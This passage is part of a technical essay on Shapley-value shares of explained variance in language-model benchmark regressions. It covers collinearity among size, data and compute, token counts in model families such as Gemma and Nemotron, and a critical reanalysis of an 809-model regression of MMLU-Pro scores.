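R² is still unique when one factor is an exact combination of the others, because the infinitely many least-squares solutions all make the same predictions. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* states more generally that the Shapley value exists whenever one can calculate the variance each subset explains, but that the formula expressing it through coefficients works only if no factor is an exact combination of the others. A program that works from the R² values will therefore return three plausible shares with no warning. The exact dependence is visible in the subset table, where each factor adds exactly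 zero when it enters last.

Independently measured compute differs slightly from 6ND, so the coefficients are technically identified. But their standard errors are very large, and the shares are almost the same as with exact collinearity.

Duplicate inputs distort the shares in a similar way. *SHAFF* (2021), which describes a way to estimate Shapley values with random forests, derives how every input's value changes when the data include extra copies of one input. In the running example with a correlation of 0.9, suppose the analyst lists size twice, as parameter count and as file size. Each copy gets 35%, which raises size's total from 55% to 70% and lowers data's share from 45% to 30%. If size and data were uncorrelated, the two copies would split size's 90%. Verdinelli and Wasserman mention a similar objection by Kumar and colleagues, that a perfectly correlated extra feature changes the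 Shapley values without changing the predictions.

Redundancy also changes the shares of factors outside the redundant group. Release date, the stand-in for algorithmic progress, had a 21% share in the previous section. If compute joins size, data and date as a fourth factor, date's share falls to 17%. If the analyst instead treats size, data and compute as a single factor, scale, date's share rises to 29%. All these regressions predict exactly the same scores. To interpret the percentage of variance attributed to algorithms, readers therefore need to know how many factors the analyst used for scale.

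### Four cases from Verdinelli and Wasserman

Verdinelli and Wasserman use four extreme cases to argue that Shapley values can mislead. Each case has d factors, which are either independent or identical. Factor 1 has coefficient β, and each of the others has coefficient γ. To assess how important factor 1 is, Verdinelli and Wasserman compare its Shapley value with the loss in explained variance from dropping it from the full regression.

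| Which factors affect the score | Relation among the factors | Loss from dropping factor 1 | Shapley value of factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only factor 1 | Independent | β² | β² |
| Only factor 1 | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| All except factor 1 | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| All except factor 1 | Identical | 0 | γ²d² (as printed) |

Both measures give sensible answers when the factors are independent. When the factors are identical and only factor 1 matters, dropping it doesn't lower the explained variance, because any of the copies can replace it, and its Shapley value is close to zero if d, the number of factors, is large. They think a reader would wrongly conclude from either number that factor 1 is unimportant. When the factors are identical and factor 1 has no effect, it still gets a positive Shapley value, which they say can be large.

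The printed value for that last case seems to be wrong. Suppose there are ten factors, with a coefficient of 0 on factor 1 and 0.1 on each of the other nine. If all ten are identical and have variance 1, the score is 0.9 times their common value plus noise, so the explained variance is 0.81. The factors are interchangeable in every regression, so by symmetry they get equal amounts. By efficiency these amounts sum to 0.81, so factor 1 gets 0.081. The printed expression gives 0.81 if d counts the nine other factors and 1.00 if it counts all ten, and both are at least ten times the correct value.

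The missing step is to divide the explained variance among the factors. Elsewhere in the same paper, Verdinelli and Wasserman give a general formula for one factor of interest and d others. In this case it reduces to γ²d²/(d + 1), which is 0.081 in the example. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* likewise gives each of p perfectly correlated factors a share of 1/p.

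The correction weakens the example but does not refute it. A factor with no effect still gets the same share of the explained variance as each factor that has an effect. That share is 10% with ten factors and 50% with two.

The two cases of identical factors are also hard to use as evidence against Shapley values, because they produce the same data. If factor 1 has a coefficient of 0.9 and the other nine have coefficients of zero, the score is 0.9 times the common value plus noise. The score is the same if factor 1 has no effect and the other nine have coefficients of 0.1 each. Factor 1's Shapley value is therefore 0.081 in both cases. The critics want a measure that gives factor 1 a large value in the first case and zero in the second, but no method that uses only the data can do this.

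Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that a factor's importance is not identified when it is perfectly correlated with the others. In that case, they would rather have a measure with an infinitely wide confidence interval than one that gives a small number, though they grant that which answer is correct is "a matter of opinion".

### Is equalising a fault?

Defenders of the method think equal shares are right when the data don't distinguish the factors. Grömping writes that with perfect correlation "there is no information whatsoever on potential differences between regressors", so their shares should be equal. The shares approach equality gradually as the correlation approaches 1, which she regards as a precaution against increasing uncertainty about the model. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* gives an extreme example, in which the output is 10⁶x₁ + x₂ and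 x₁ = 10⁶x₂. Almost all of the output seems to come from x₁, yet the two variables get equal shares. The paper calls this "quite reasonable", because one can calculate the output from either variable alone.

This argument is convincing for perfect correlation but less so for a correlation of 0.9, where the data contain some information about the coefficients. The amount depends on the number of models. In the running example, the coefficients on size and data differ by 0.4. With 20 models whose errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.6, so an analyst couldn't tell which coefficient is larger, and shares of 55% and 45% might be a fair summary of what anyone knows. With 800 models the standard error is about 0.1, and the difference is clear. But the shares are still 55% and 45%, because they depend on the correlation and not on sample size. Near-equal shares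 therefore can't be only a response to ignorance about the coefficients, because then they would become less equal as data accumulate.

Correlation between the factors changes the quantity that a Shapley share estimates, whereas it leaves the quantity that an ordinary coefficient estimates unchanged and widens its confidence interval. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, prefer the coefficient's behavior. The wider interval makes the uncertainty visible in the output. In the running example, a correlation of 0.9 makes the standard error of each coefficient 2.3 times what it would be without correlation, for the same noise and number of models.

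Grömping has a better argument, which is about causes. An analyst who knows all the coefficients exactly may still not know why the factors are correlated. She compares two causal models with three factors that lead to the same linear regression. In the first, factor 1 influences the other two, and they influence the outcome. The coefficient on factor 1 can then be zero because the other two factors carry its whole effect, but it would be odd to call factor 1 unimportant. In the second, factor 2 influences factors 1 and 3, and factor 1 has no influence on the outcome, so a share of zero for factor 1 is reasonable. The two models can't be distinguished from the regression alone, so she doesn't think a factor with a zero coefficient should always be required to have a share of zero.

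The share that compute should get depends on how developers choose model size and data. Suppose they first set a compute budget and then divide it between a larger model and more data. The budget is then a cause of both size and data, even though it adds nothing to a regression that includes them. Crediting compute first would give it 80% of the explained variance when size and data are uncorrelated, and 99% when their correlation is 0.9. If developers instead choose size and data for separate reasons, and compute is just the amount the training run uses, then compute has no effect of its own and its share should arguably be zero. Its Shapley shares, 43% with no correlation and 35% with a correlation of 0.9, fall between these answers and are right under neither account.

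The average is defensible as a hedge between causal accounts, but a crude one, because it gives every ordering the same weight however plausible it is. Most analysts know something about how developers plan a training run, so Kruskal's advice to average only when the factors have no known order applies here.

The critics have a stronger case when someone uses the shares to decide what to change. At every correlation in the running example, adding a standard deviation of size raises the predicted score three times as much as adding a standard deviation of data. Yet most readers would take shares of 55% and 45% to mean that the two are about equally effective. Grömping herself warns that an intervention can change the correlations among the factors as well as the factor it targets, and that dividing R² is less useful for setting priorities than its users might think. She still considers factors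 with large shares natural candidates for intervention when there is no agreed theory of the causes.

Larry Wasserman, one of the two critics, has since co-written a paper more sympathetic to crediting correlated factors. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) argue in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that the right measure depends on its purpose. For choosing which features to collect or keep, they treat shared information as redundant and count only what each feature adds to the rest. They consider it legitimate to credit several correlated features when the purpose is to describe which ones carry the information a prediction relies on, even if one of them adds nothing once the others are known.

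Du and colleagues propose an alternative to Shapley shares. When two features are identical, their measure gives each the whole of the explained variance, while the Shapley value gives each half. With coefficients of 0.6 and 0.2, each feature gets 0.64 instead of 0.32. They reason that both features carry the same information, so there is no need to divide it. The values don't add up to R², so a reader can't mistake them for separate portions of it.

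By contrast, *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* calls it "undesirable" to credit factors that predict the outcome only through their correlation with other factors, and proposes an alternative that gives them no credit. For benchmark regressions, whether such a factor deserves credit probably depends on the question. It deserves some if the aim is to learn which published facts about a model help predict its score, but none if the aim is to learn how the score would change if a developer doubled the training data and changed nothing else.

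A very small Shapley value is easier to interpret than a large one. Iooss and Prieur note that a value close to zero means that a factor matters neither by itself nor through its correlations, so one can ignore it. The Shapley value is an average of rises in R², none of which can be negative, so if the average is tiny, none of the rises can be large. How small the value must be depends on the number of factors. With ten factors, a Shapley value of 0.01 still allows a factor to explain up to 10% of the variance in scores by itself.

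## How size, data and compute move together in real model families

Developers largely determine how strongly model size and training data are correlated, because they choose how many tokens to train each model in a family on. Published token counts show three designs. Some developers train every size on the same data, and some use a fixed number of tokens per parameter. Others give larger models more data, but not in proportion to their size.

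The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much a correlation hurts a regression. For two factors with correlation r it is

VIF = 1/(1 − r²)

Correlation between the factors multiplies the variance of each estimated coefficient by the variance inflation factor (VIF), so an analyst needs roughly VIF times as many models to get the same precision. The VIF is 1 when the factors are uncorrelated and 5.3 at the correlation of 0.9 used in the running example.

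### Token counts in eight families

Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, is the classic example of a model family trained on a constant amount of data. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a study of how language models recall facts, reports 300 billion training tokens for every Pythia model and 36 trillion for every Qwen3 model from Alibaba. Meta's large models were trained on nearly the same amount of data as each other. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of mostly open-weight models, lists 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 70B and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B.

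The best-known fixed ratio is 20 tokens per parameter. It comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The chip company Cerebras used the same ratio for a whole model family, Cerebras-GPT, in 2023. Recent open models use far more data per parameter. Epoch AI lists 554 tokens per parameter for Qwen2.5-32B, and its *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022.

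Google trained its larger Gemma models on more tokens. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens for the models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. That is 2,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 520 for the largest. *Gemma 2* (2024) lists 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens for the previous generation's three sizes, from smallest to largest.

Developers also disclosed training token counts for two mixture-of-experts families with 2026 releases. In NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, the largest model, Ultra, was trained on the least data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 25 trillion tokens for both Super and the smaller Nano, while *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 20 trillion for Ultra. DeepSeek (2026) trained the two models in its V4 series on 32 and 33 trillion tokens.

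| Family | Size (N), billions | Training data (D), trillions of tokens | Compute (6ND), FLOP | Correlation of log N and log D | VIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.16 to 12 | 0.3 for all | 2.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.2 × 10²² | undefined | undefined |
| Qwen3 (dense) | 0.6 to 32 | 36 for all | 1.3 × 10²³ to 6.9 × 10²⁴ | undefined | undefined |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | 70, 405 | 15, 15.6 | 6.3 × 10²⁴, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1 (two models) | infinite |
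| Cerebras-GPT | 0.11 to 13 | 20 tokens per parameter | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ to 2.0 × 10²² | 1 | infinite |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 2, 8, 13 | 2.4 × 10²² to 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.98 | 31 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 2, 4, 12, 14 | 1.2 × 10²² to 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.98 | 26 |
| Nemotron 3 | 3, 12.7, 55 (active) | 25, 25, 20 | 4.5 × 10²³ to 6.6 × 10²⁴ | −0.87 | about 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 13, 49 (active) | 32, 33 | 2.5 × 10²⁴, 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 (two models) | infinite |

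(The correlations use the sizes in the table, which are rounded. With so few models per family, rounding can change the VIF noticeably.)

When data is constant, the correlation is undefined because log D doesn't vary. With only two models, the correlation is always 1 or −1 if both factors differ, so it doesn't show anything about the developer's policy. Gemma 3 is a more useful case. Its VIF of 26 means the standard errors are about five times what they would be if size and data were uncorrelated, and the family has only four models.

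### Shares that the design fixes

In the first two designs, an analyst dividing one family's explained variance among size, data and compute could work out each factor's share before testing any of the models.

When all models in a family are trained on the same number of tokens, data explains none of the variance in their scores and gets a Shapley share of zero, however much it affects performance. Log compute is then log size plus a constant, so size and compute are interchangeable in every regression and each gets half of the explained variance.

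When the ratio of training data to model size is fixed, size, data and compute are all perfectly correlated on a log scale, since log C equals 2 log N plus a constant. The three factors are then interchangeable, so each has a Shapley share of one third of the explained variance.

Neither result depends on the benchmark. Scale may predict scores better on one benchmark than on another, so R² would differ, but the percentages are the same as long as R² isn't zero. Testing more sizes from the same family wouldn't change them either. To tell the effects of size and data apart, an analyst needs models in which the two vary separately, either from a deliberate training experiment or from other families.

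The two designs give very different shares, yet a tiny change in the token counts can turn one into the other. DeepSeek's abstract describes both V4 models as trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, while its introduction gives 32 trillion for the smaller model and 33 trillion for the larger. Entering 32 for both gives shares of 50% for size, 0% for data and 50% for compute, while entering 32 and 33 gives each factor a third. Two models are too few for a serious regression, but the same thing happens in a larger family if tokens rise slightly and steadily with size. R² depends on how closely a factor correlates with the scores, not on how widely it varies, so a 3% increase in data can get as large a share as a fourfold increase in size.

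Data can get a share of the explained variance without affecting scores, even when token counts fall as model size increases. In Nemotron 3, if the log-odds scores rose linearly with log N and data had no effect, data would still get 25% of the explained variance.

### Gemma 3 on three benchmarks

Gemma 3's uneven design almost determines the shares. Google DeepMind publishes scores for all four sizes, so one can run the regression on real results. The table uses SimpleQA (short factual questions), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The coefficients come from regressing the log-odds of the score on the natural logarithms of size and data. The scores aren't corrected for guessing, because the smallest model's 19.2% on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing.

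| Benchmark | Coefficient on size | Coefficient on data | Size's share | Data's share | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.59 | −0.18 | 34.5% | 31.7% | 33.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.73 | 0.05 | 34.0% | 32.2% | 33.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.17 | 0.29 | 33.1% | 33.2% | 33.6% |

The coefficients differ widely between benchmarks, but the Shapley shares hardly change. More data appears to lower the score on SimpleQA, and it appears to matter more than size on GPQA Diamond. Neither result is reliable, because each regression estimates three coefficients, including the constant, from four models. The shares would be similar even in extreme cases, with data getting 32% if the scores followed size exactly and 34% if they followed data exactly.

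Size, data and compute get about equal shares on three quite different benchmarks because of the token counts Google chose. The agreement across benchmarks is therefore not evidence that the three factors contribute equally.

### What pooling loosens

Combining model families helps separate size from data only if the families have different designs. The first Gemma generation had a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion, according to *Gemma* (2024). Pooling all nine models from the three generations lowers the correlation between size and data only from 0.98 to 0.97, and the VIF is still 19.

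Models from many developers are much better in this respect. Epoch AI's table has token counts for 33 models released between 2022 and 2025, a few of them estimates. Across these, log active parameters and log tokens correlate at only 0.40, which gives a VIF of 1.2. The models with 70 to 73 billion parameters show why:

| Model | Release | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion tokens |
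| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 2 trillion |
| Qwen-72B | November 2023 | 3 trillion |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 7 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion |

Data varies thirteenfold here while size barely changes. In other pairs, such as Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-70B, size varies tenfold while data stays fixed at 2 trillion tokens. A pooled regression can therefore separate the effects of size and data, which no family in the first table allows.

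### What pooling brings in

In the last table, the models with more data are mostly the newer ones. Across the 33 models, log tokens correlate at 0.82 with release date, twice as strongly as with size. With more than two factors, the r² in the VIF formula becomes the R² from regressing one factor on all the others. Adding release date to the regression raises data's VIF from 1.2 to 3.8. Pooling removes most of the old problem but makes data hard to tell apart from algorithmic progress, so a Shapley split will give each of them some of the credit for the other.

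The correlations also depend on the measure of size. Release date correlates at 0.18 with active parameters but at 0.34 with total parameters, because several of the recent models are very large mixtures of experts.

Pooling models from different developers can also make the amount of training data correlate with the developer. In a pool of the seven Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and the six dense Qwen3 models, size and data correlate at only 0.39. But the data column contains only two values, 0.3 trillion tokens for every Pythia model and 36 trillion for every Qwen3 model, so it carries the same information as a developer label. Any advantage Alibaba had in filtering text, choosing an architecture or training the model after its main run would therefore count as an effect of data. If the regression also included the developer label, the two columns would receive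 equal Shapley shares.

Larger pools have a milder version of this problem, but they may also contain fewer distinct models than they seem to. In the 809-model dataset of Mertens and colleagues, 770 leaderboard entries derive from 211 base models. These entries take their token counts from the base models, so hundreds of rows add no new combination of size and data.

Data quality and architecture are harder to handle because D measures only the number of tokens, not their content. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, remark that even a trillion tokens would be useless if they were all the word "the". They predicted the benchmark scores of 92 open models, first from parameter and token counts alone and then with details of the architecture and data added. The extra details reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by about 3% on a set of mathematics questions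 and 28% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. One useful detail was the proportion of code in the training data. Models trained on a higher proportion of code tended to score better on programming but, above roughly 20 to 25%, worse on language tasks.

An omitted detail distorts the shares only if it also correlates with the factors in the regression. Liu and colleagues think this is likely. They expect popular choices of architecture and data composition to change over time, and note that existing models "intertwine a number of design decisions". The distortion from omitting architecture may be limited. With size and tokens held fixed, and after correcting for small-study bias, they estimated that common architectural choices, such as how a model encodes word positions, changed accuracy by only about 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. They found data composition more important,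 and many developers describe it only vaguely.

Models can also learn different amounts from the same number of tokens. Gemma 3 learned by distillation, which means that at each position it trained on a larger model's probabilities for the next token and not just on the token that came next. Fourteen trillion such tokens are probably not equivalent to fourteen trillion tokens of ordinary text, and 6ND leaves out the larger model's compute.

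Such differences also occur within single families. Nemotron 3 Nano has standard mixture-of-experts layers, whereas Super and Ultra have a newer kind that NVIDIA introduced to get more accuracy from the same number of parameters. Because architecture changes with size in this family, even a within-family regression would attribute some of the new layers' benefit to size.

### Closed models

Outsiders can't check these correlations for the leading closed models. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), which tests several commercial models, notes that OpenAI has disclosed neither the parameter count nor the training data of GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. They therefore can't tell whether OpenAI trains its models of different sizes on the same number of tokens, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, or on something in between. Depending on the answer, data's within-family share could be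 anywhere from zero to a third.

Developers sometimes release a model's weights without disclosing how much data it was trained on. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives detailed parameter counts, the number of chips and a data cutoff of January 2025, but omits the token counts that the reports on the three earlier generations included. The smallest Gemma 4 model, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on several benchmarks. More data per parameter might explain part of that, as might better training methods or the step-by-step reasoning that Gemma 4 adds before it answers. Without token counts, a regression can't separate the effect of data from the other two.

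When a model's token count is unpublished, analysts can either drop the model or use an estimate. Liu and colleagues required published figures for both size and tokens, which excludes every closed model. Mertens and colleagues collected token counts by hand from developers' pages and papers. For large proprietary models, they found only estimates from one website, LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain.

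Estimates can also create the collinearity that an analyst wants to measure. Epoch AI lists 29 trillion training tokens for Mistral Large 2 without citing a published count, and the figure matches Epoch AI's compute estimate divided by six times the parameter count. If the figure was calculated that way, it adds no information about data beyond what size and compute already provide. Assuming 20 tokens per parameter for every closed model would produce a perfect correlation between size and data among those models, regardless of how much data the developers used.

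## Regressions across hundreds of released models

Mertens and colleagues wanted to study the frontier, where many models are closed, so they accepted uncertain compute figures for some closed models. They asked whether leading developers have a "secret sauce", meaning techniques of their own that produce higher scores from the same compute. A single regression produced two results that seem to conflict. Compute accounts for 32% of the variance in scores across 809 models, but for 77% to 88% of the score of the best model at a given time.

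### Shares of the variance

The 809 models came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and the benchmark is MMLU-Pro. The regression is

log-odds score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + residual

The regression divides releases into three periods of three or four quarters each. It includes a separate effect for each of ten major developers, such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and groups the remaining developers into three categories by the size of their models. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.789, enough to lift a score from 30% to 49%.

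Dividing any other effect by 0.789 gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect. For example, models from the last period have log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first period with the same compute and developer. Using 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times as much compute would raise the log-odds by the same amount. Mertens and colleagues call this gain between periods shared algorithmic progress.

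The Shapley split has three factors, which are compute, the periods as a group and the developers as a group, and they can be added to the regression in six orders. The regression has an R² of 0.526. Compute accounts for 32% of the total variance, or 61% of the explained variance. Periods and developers together account for 21%, and 47% remains unexplained. Mertens and colleagues attribute the unexplained part to differences between individual models, with causes such as fine-tuning, specialisation and experiments that happened to work.

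They repeat the regression on models from the ten major developers alone, then on the lower-compute and higher-compute halves of that group. The last column converts the period effect into compute. They publish only the first entry in that column, and the other three are calculated from their coefficients.

| Sample | Models | R² | Unexplained | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Shared progress, as a multiple of compute |
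|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.526 | 47% | 0.79 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.637 | 36% | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Their smaller models | 61 | 0.683 | 32% | 1.10 | 1.7 |
| Their larger models | 61 | 0.614 | 39% | 0.47 | 51 |

Compute's share of the total variance rises to 45% among the major developers, probably because this sample leaves out thousands of small decisions by hobbyists and non-profits. Shared progress accounts for between 3% and 10% in the four samples.

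The introduction gives the developer share as 14–18%, while the results section gives 14–34%. The narrower range fits the first two samples. Among all 809 models, periods and developers together account for 21%, and periods never account for less than 3%, so developers account for at most 18%. The 34% must come from one of the two half-samples. Because the models are split by compute, compute varies less within each half, so the other factors account for more of the variance even if their effects are the same.

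Chance also inflates explained variance more in small samples. Even if developer labels had nothing to do with scores, ten of them would explain about 7% of the variance across 122 models when entered first, and about 15% across 61. The published shares come from ordinary R², which doesn't correct for this. The 14% for developers in the 122-model sample is therefore weaker evidence of a secret sauce than the similar figure from all 809 models, where chance would account for only 1.5%.

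### The share of one model's score

MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a public summary of the study, states that scale alone explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. To get this figure, Mertens and colleagues took the best-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For each model, they added up the regression's terms in log-odds and calculated the percentage of the sum that came from compute, which is different from a share of variance. Compute's percentage was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

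Such a percentage needs a starting point, because log compute has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if one counts compute from about 10¹⁸ FLOP. GPT-4.5's 88% is then the part that compute contributes to its lead over an imaginary model from a small developer in the first period, trained with four billion times less compute and scoring about 0.1%. Other starting points give other percentages:

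| Compute counted from | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 77% | 88% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 62% | 84% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 34% | 78% |

The choice of zero changes the size of compute's share, especially for the older model, but the share is higher for GPT-4.5 in every row. The choice therefore doesn't affect the claim that frontier scores have become more dependent on compute.

The 32% and the 88% differ because they measure different things. The variance calculation compares the 809 models, most of which are fairly close in compute. The model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as the one at the 5th. Among the major developers' models, the one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute to match the one at the 90th. That gap is large between two typical models on a leaderboard but small compared with a factor of four billion.

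### From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5

According to the abstract, compute explains 80–90% of "performance differences" at the frontier, but the difference between two models is a third quantity, which Mertens and colleagues calculate separately. After correction for guessing, Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. The terms of the regression add up on this scale, so dividing the gain doesn't require averaging over orderings of the factors, unlike the splits of a predicted gain in the next section.

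| Source of the gain | Published account | With the coefficients for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Model-specific | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 |

(The published parts sum to 2.6 because of rounding.)

In the published account, compute contributes 115% of the gain, and the model-specific term, −1.3, subtracts about half of the total. About two thirds of the −1.3 comes from the older model, Llama 2 70B, scoring above its prediction, and the rest comes from GPT-4.5 scoring below its own. The regression predicts only 15% for Llama 2 70B, which scored twice that, and 90% for GPT-4.5, which is not far above its actual score.

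That is partly because of how Mertens and colleagues chose the two models. The top scorer of a period is likely to have done better than its compute would suggest. If they had started from a typical Meta model with the same compute, the gain would have been 3.4, and compute would have accounted for 86% of it.

The second column applies the coefficients from the 61 larger models of major developers, which are arguably more relevant to the frontier. Compute's part falls from 2.9 to 1.7, or 68% of the gain. Compute is still the largest part, but shared progress and developer combined are now close behind.

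The compute figures matter just as much, because an overestimate of compute looks the same in this account as an inefficient model. GPT-4.5's 10^27.6 FLOP is an outside estimate, since OpenAI hasn't published the model's size. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute's part of the gain would be 2.1 and the model-specific term about −0.6. If it were four times lower, GPT-4.5 would score exactly what the regression predicts.

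Mertens and colleagues address this concern by repeating the analysis without the 16 models whose figures came from LifeArchitect.ai. The best remaining model in the last period is DeepSeek-V3, which scores 73.2%. Compute now contributes 1.5 to the gain. The table lists a total gain of 2.5, but the two scores imply 1.8, so the listed total seems to be left over from the GPT-4.5 table. With a total of 1.8, compute's share would be about 80%. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scaling is still the main source of frontier gains.

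The check, however, overstates the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the study's compute figure, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches 6ND with all 671 billion parameters. With only the active parameters, compute is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times that of Llama 2 70B. At the same 0.789 per power of ten, compute's part of the gain drops from 1.5 to 0.5, about a quarter of the total. A full correction would require recalculating compute for every mixture-of-experts model and refitting the regression, which would also change the coefficients. Until then, the check without outside estimates gives little support to the claim that compute dominates at the frontier. The error may also help explain why DeepSeek has the lowest estimated efficiency of the ten major developers.

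### The opposite result for small models

In the same regression, compute's contribution is negative when the comparison is between small models. Mertens and colleagues looked for the model from a major developer that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro with the least compute. In January 2023 this was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. Later it was NVIDIA's Minitron 4B, which used 10^21.4 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much. Their scores were similar, at 16.6% and 18.0%. Lower compute contributed −1.4 in log-odds, and shared progress (+0.7) and developer (+0.8) offset this. When small developers are included, the reduction in compute is about 8,000-fold.

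Some of that reduction in compute arises because the figure of 10^21.4 FLOP leaves out the training of Minitron's parent model. NVIDIA made Minitron by cutting parameters out of a model with 15 billion and retraining what was left, using the larger model as a teacher. The figure covers only the retraining, and for a model with 4 billion parameters it corresponds to about 100 billion tokens. Mertens and colleagues count teacher models among the techniques that make up a secret sauce, which is reasonable for a developer that already owns a large model, but a newcomer wouldn't necessarily be able to reach the same score with a fiftieth of the compute.

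### What the coefficients can bear

This regression combines model size and training data into one variable, compute (6ND), so doubling the parameters and doubling the tokens must each raise the log-odds by the same 0.24. If doubling size helps more than doubling data, a developer that trains small models on many tokens will look inefficient, and the regression will attribute the shortfall to the developer or the model. The 32% is the share for the product of size and data, and the study provides no way to divide it between the two.

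The estimated effect of compute is also much larger for the smaller models (1.10) than for the larger ones (0.47). The gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Scores may rise less steeply at high compute, or the compute figures for large models may be less accurate, which would lower the estimate because random errors in a factor pull its coefficient towards zero.

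A lower coefficient on compute makes algorithmic progress look larger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from scores on many benchmarks, explains that if compute does less to raise capabilities, other factors must account for more of the observed improvement. In the regressions of Mertens and colleagues, shared progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.7 for the smaller models and by 51 for the larger ones. The 1.7 estimate has a very wide margin of error, but the headline figure of 7.5 plainly does not apply to models of every size.

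The timing of shared progress is also odd. In the full sample, the period effect is 0.702 for the middle period and 0.692 for the last, so all of the progress happened between the first two periods. A change in the kind of models people submitted to the leaderboard seems a more likely explanation than the field learning nothing useful between early 2024 and early 2025.

Estimates of developer effects are least reliable for the companies that readers probably care about most. OpenAI's effect is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692. This is equivalent to using ten times the compute of a small developer, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 550 times (treating the compute coefficient as known). NVIDIA has the highest efficiency of the ten major developers in the full sample, equivalent to about 61 times the compute. Among the larger models it has the lowest, with every other developer at least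 2.0 ahead in log-odds. A few unusual models could cause this reversal, but whatever the cause, it is hard to reconcile with a fixed company advantage that applies to every model a developer trains.

Many of the 809 models also share a base model, with between three and four leaderboard entries per base model on average. Fine-tuned versions of one base model have the same recorded compute but different scores, so compute can't explain the differences among them. These differences add to the unexplained 47%, and removing the fine-tuned versions would probably raise compute's share. Mertens and colleagues cluster their standard errors by developer, which allows for related models when judging the coefficients, but they give no margins of error for the Shapley shares.

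Their other robustness checks mostly change the form of the regression. They tried two asymmetric versions of the log-odds curve, quarterly periods, and a smooth time trend instead of periods, and the shares hardly changed. Adding IBM, Mistral or Tencent to the major developers also made little difference. They also let the effect of compute differ by period. The estimated effect was 0.16 higher in the last period than in the first, with a standard error of 0.19, which is consistent with both a constant effect and a substantial rise. These checks are useful for testing whether the results depend on the choice of formula, but they all keep the combined measure of compute and the many related models in the sample, which raise more serious doubts.

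Changing the benchmark affects the results somewhat more. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute accounts for 75% of the first leading model's score and 73% of the last one's, so its share no longer rises. Shared progress has the same effect as an 11-fold increase in compute, and the efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grows from 41-fold to 186-fold.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found much larger differences between tasks. He fitted a curve to the scores of 4,395 leaderboard models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, with parameter count as the only factor. R² was 0.52 for Ruin Names, a task about humorous misspellings, and 0.12 for Web of Lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. The variance share for size on one benchmark therefore doesn't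 reliably predict its share on another. After adjusting for size, models that did well on one subtask still tended to do well on the rest, with an average rank correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.64 before the adjustment. Something other than parameter count therefore makes some models better at the subtasks in general. Token count, which his curves leave out, is an obvious candidate.

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they also use a lot of compute while answering and the data don't record how much. Including these models didn't change the variance shares but made frontier progress look less dependent on scale. This kind of reasoning has since become standard in leading models, so the 88% for GPT-4.5 shouldn't be assumed to apply to them.

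### Other quantities that researchers divide

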